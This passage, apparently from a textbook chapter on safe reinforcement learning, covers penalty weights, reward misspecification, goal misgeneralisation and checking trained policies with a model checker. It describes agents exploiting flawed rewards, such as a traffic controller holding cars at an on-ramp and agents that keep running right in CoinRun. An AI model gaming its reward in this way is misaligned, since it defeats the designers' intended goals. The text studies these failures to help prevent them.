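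Freitag and colleagues' remedy kept the final weights the same. The agent first trained on the task reward alone and switched to the full reward once it had learned well enough. At weight 1, these agents earned at least as much task reward as the ordinary ones on nearly every task. Erasing the network at the switch lowered performance substantially, while erasing the stored experience made little difference. The improvement came from starting the second stage with a network that could already do the task.

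They also tested a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal, and evaluated every agent using a reward with penalty weight 0.1. Agents trained with weight 0.2 appeared to do best, better than those trained with 0.1. In this setting they left out a penalty for collisions, because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy.

For a designer with safe weights, both studies point the same way. When training fails like this, changing the target weights is the wrong repair, but changing them over time can work. The catch is that an agent in the first stage has no penalty to keep it safe, so this belongs in a simulator. (Freitag and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation.)

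### Networks that cannot follow the best policy

An agent can also fail to learn the optimal policy because its network cannot represent it. Suppose the delivery robot's network can't produce the sequence of turns that the main road needs. The best it can do at λ = 30 is the shortcut, which earns 7 points, compared with 5.7 for the back lane. The shortcut is also the best route found by a robot that never tried the main road during training.

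Changing the weights does help in this case. Raising the penalty still never raises the cost of the best policy that the network can represent. Without the main road, the robot switches from the shortcut to the back lane at λ = 44.4. As long as the network can represent some policy comfortably under the limit, a large enough penalty makes its best policy safe. But the threshold depends on the network, so the designer can't find it from a model of the environment alone.

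Paternain and colleagues' agents had a restriction of this kind built in. Their policy added random noise of fixed size to every movement, so they could not follow any path exactly. A weight computed for unrestricted policies would not have accounted for this noise.

They also prove a bound that keeps two sources of error apart. If the network family can imitate any policy to within ε′, then the value that their algorithm converges to is too low by at most

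(B + ‖λ\*‖₁) ε′/(1 − γ),

where B is the largest possible reward and ‖λ\*‖₁ the sum of the optimal multipliers. Inexact optimisation adds its own error β on the other side, along with terms for the step size and the stopping tolerance. With B = 1, multipliers that add up to 2, γ = 0.95 and ε′ = 0.01, the network's share is 0.6. The theorem is about the value of the dual problem, so it says nothing direct about whether the policy at the end of training meets the limit.

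### Rewards that agents exploit, and goals that come apart

Better optimisation fixes the failures above, but it makes matters worse when the reward itself is wrong. The standard reference is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022), which found its capability thresholds by training agents of different capability on flawed rewards in four environments.

They sort the flaws into three kinds. A traffic controller's reward, for example, may put too little weight on a relevant term, such as the emissions from hard acceleration. It may measure the wrong thing, such as average speed when the city cares about travel time. Or it may measure the right thing over too small an area, such as the highway but not the side streets.

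Only misweighting can be fixed by changing the weights. A controller rewarded for average speed can hold cars back at an on-ramp to keep the highway moving. Changing the weight on average speed doesn't prevent this, so the designer has to add a term for the waiting cars.

In Singh and colleagues' survival game, the achievement flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. If the penalty were based on these flags, an agent could keep killing cows after the first without further penalty, so Singh and colleagues counted every kill instead.

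They also tried learning the ethical reward from labelled pairs of episodes. In one version of the game, no episode in the training data contained more than one violation, and the learned reward rated three violations higher than one when the game score was high. Increasing the weight on such a reward magnifies the error, and correcting it requires training data that includes episodes with more violations.

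A learned agent can also fail when the reward is good. Suppose the training city marks every safe road with blue signs, and the robot learns to follow blue signs. It earns the full reward in training, but in a new city where the blue signs lead to the ring road, it follows them there, even if the reward clearly favours another route. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran to the right anyway.

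No choice of weights can prevent a robot from learning to follow blue signs instead of avoiding collisions if the two goals produce the same behavior in the training city. The two policies then have identical value vectors there, so they tie at every choice of weights. Training in places where the goals lead to different behavior can separate them, as can checking the policy in such places before anyone relies on it.

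### Checking the policy that training returned

If the designer has a model, there is a more direct route than arguing from the weights to the agent. The trained policy is a fixed function, so a model checker can compute its collision probability. The tool COOL-MC, which Gross (2026) uses in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, does this in three steps:

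1. Start in the initial state and query the network for its action.
2. Add every state that can follow, with its probability, and query the network again in each new state, until no new states turn up.
3. Hand the result to the model checker Storm. With the choices fixed, it is a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability of any event of interest in it.

Storm computes this number on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, so a rare collision that simulated trips might miss still counts in proportion to its probability.

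A language model wrote the weights of Gross's networks directly, without reinforcement learning, but this makes no difference to the check. The results show why looking at a policy's individual decisions is a poor substitute for it. In one environment, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two of the networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of all states, yet both completed the jobs with probability 1 because their bad decisions were in states that did not affect the outcome.

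The opposite happened under a stricter rule, that the taxi never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. Corrections from a list of optimal actions raised one network's share of optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but lowered its probability of satisfying the rule from 1 to 0. Feeding the model checker's result back to the language model fixed this in one round.

The experiments also show ties between optimal policies causing problems in practice. Six networks written only to finish both jobs did so with probability 1, so all were optimal for that goal, but two of them broke the fuel rule with certainty. The same six were then given a third job, which none had been written for, and two never completed it. Those two made their mistakes in states that come after the second job, which a check of the two-job task does not cover.

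A passed check proves that this network keeps the collision probability within the limit in this model, from the modelled starting state. The check doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so a robot trained with the unsafe weight λ = 10 passes if it happens to have learned to take the main road. A pass doesn't prove that another network trained with the same weights would pass too. Errors in the transition probabilities affect the check just as they affect the choice of weights.

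Gross's largest model has only 16,496 states, and his networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. His method supports only policies that choose one action per state.

That last restriction can cause problems for agents that randomise. Suppose the trained robot takes the shortcut on 40% of trips, the main road on 30% and the back lane on 30%. Its collision probability is 0.049, just within the limit. If the designer turns this into a fixed policy by always choosing the most likely action, the robot takes the shortcut every time and its collision probability rises to 0.10. The designer therefore has to check the policy that will run.

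Without a model, the designer can only test. A limit of 0.05 required 59 collision-free trips, but a limit of 0.001, which Paternain and colleagues required for each obstacle, takes 2,995. If the designer retrains and retests until some policy passes, the chance of accepting an unsafe one grows with each round. A policy whose risk is exactly at the limit has nearly a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, so after about 14 rounds with such policies, at least one has more likely than not passed. Repeated model checking does not have this problem, since an unsafe policy fails every time.
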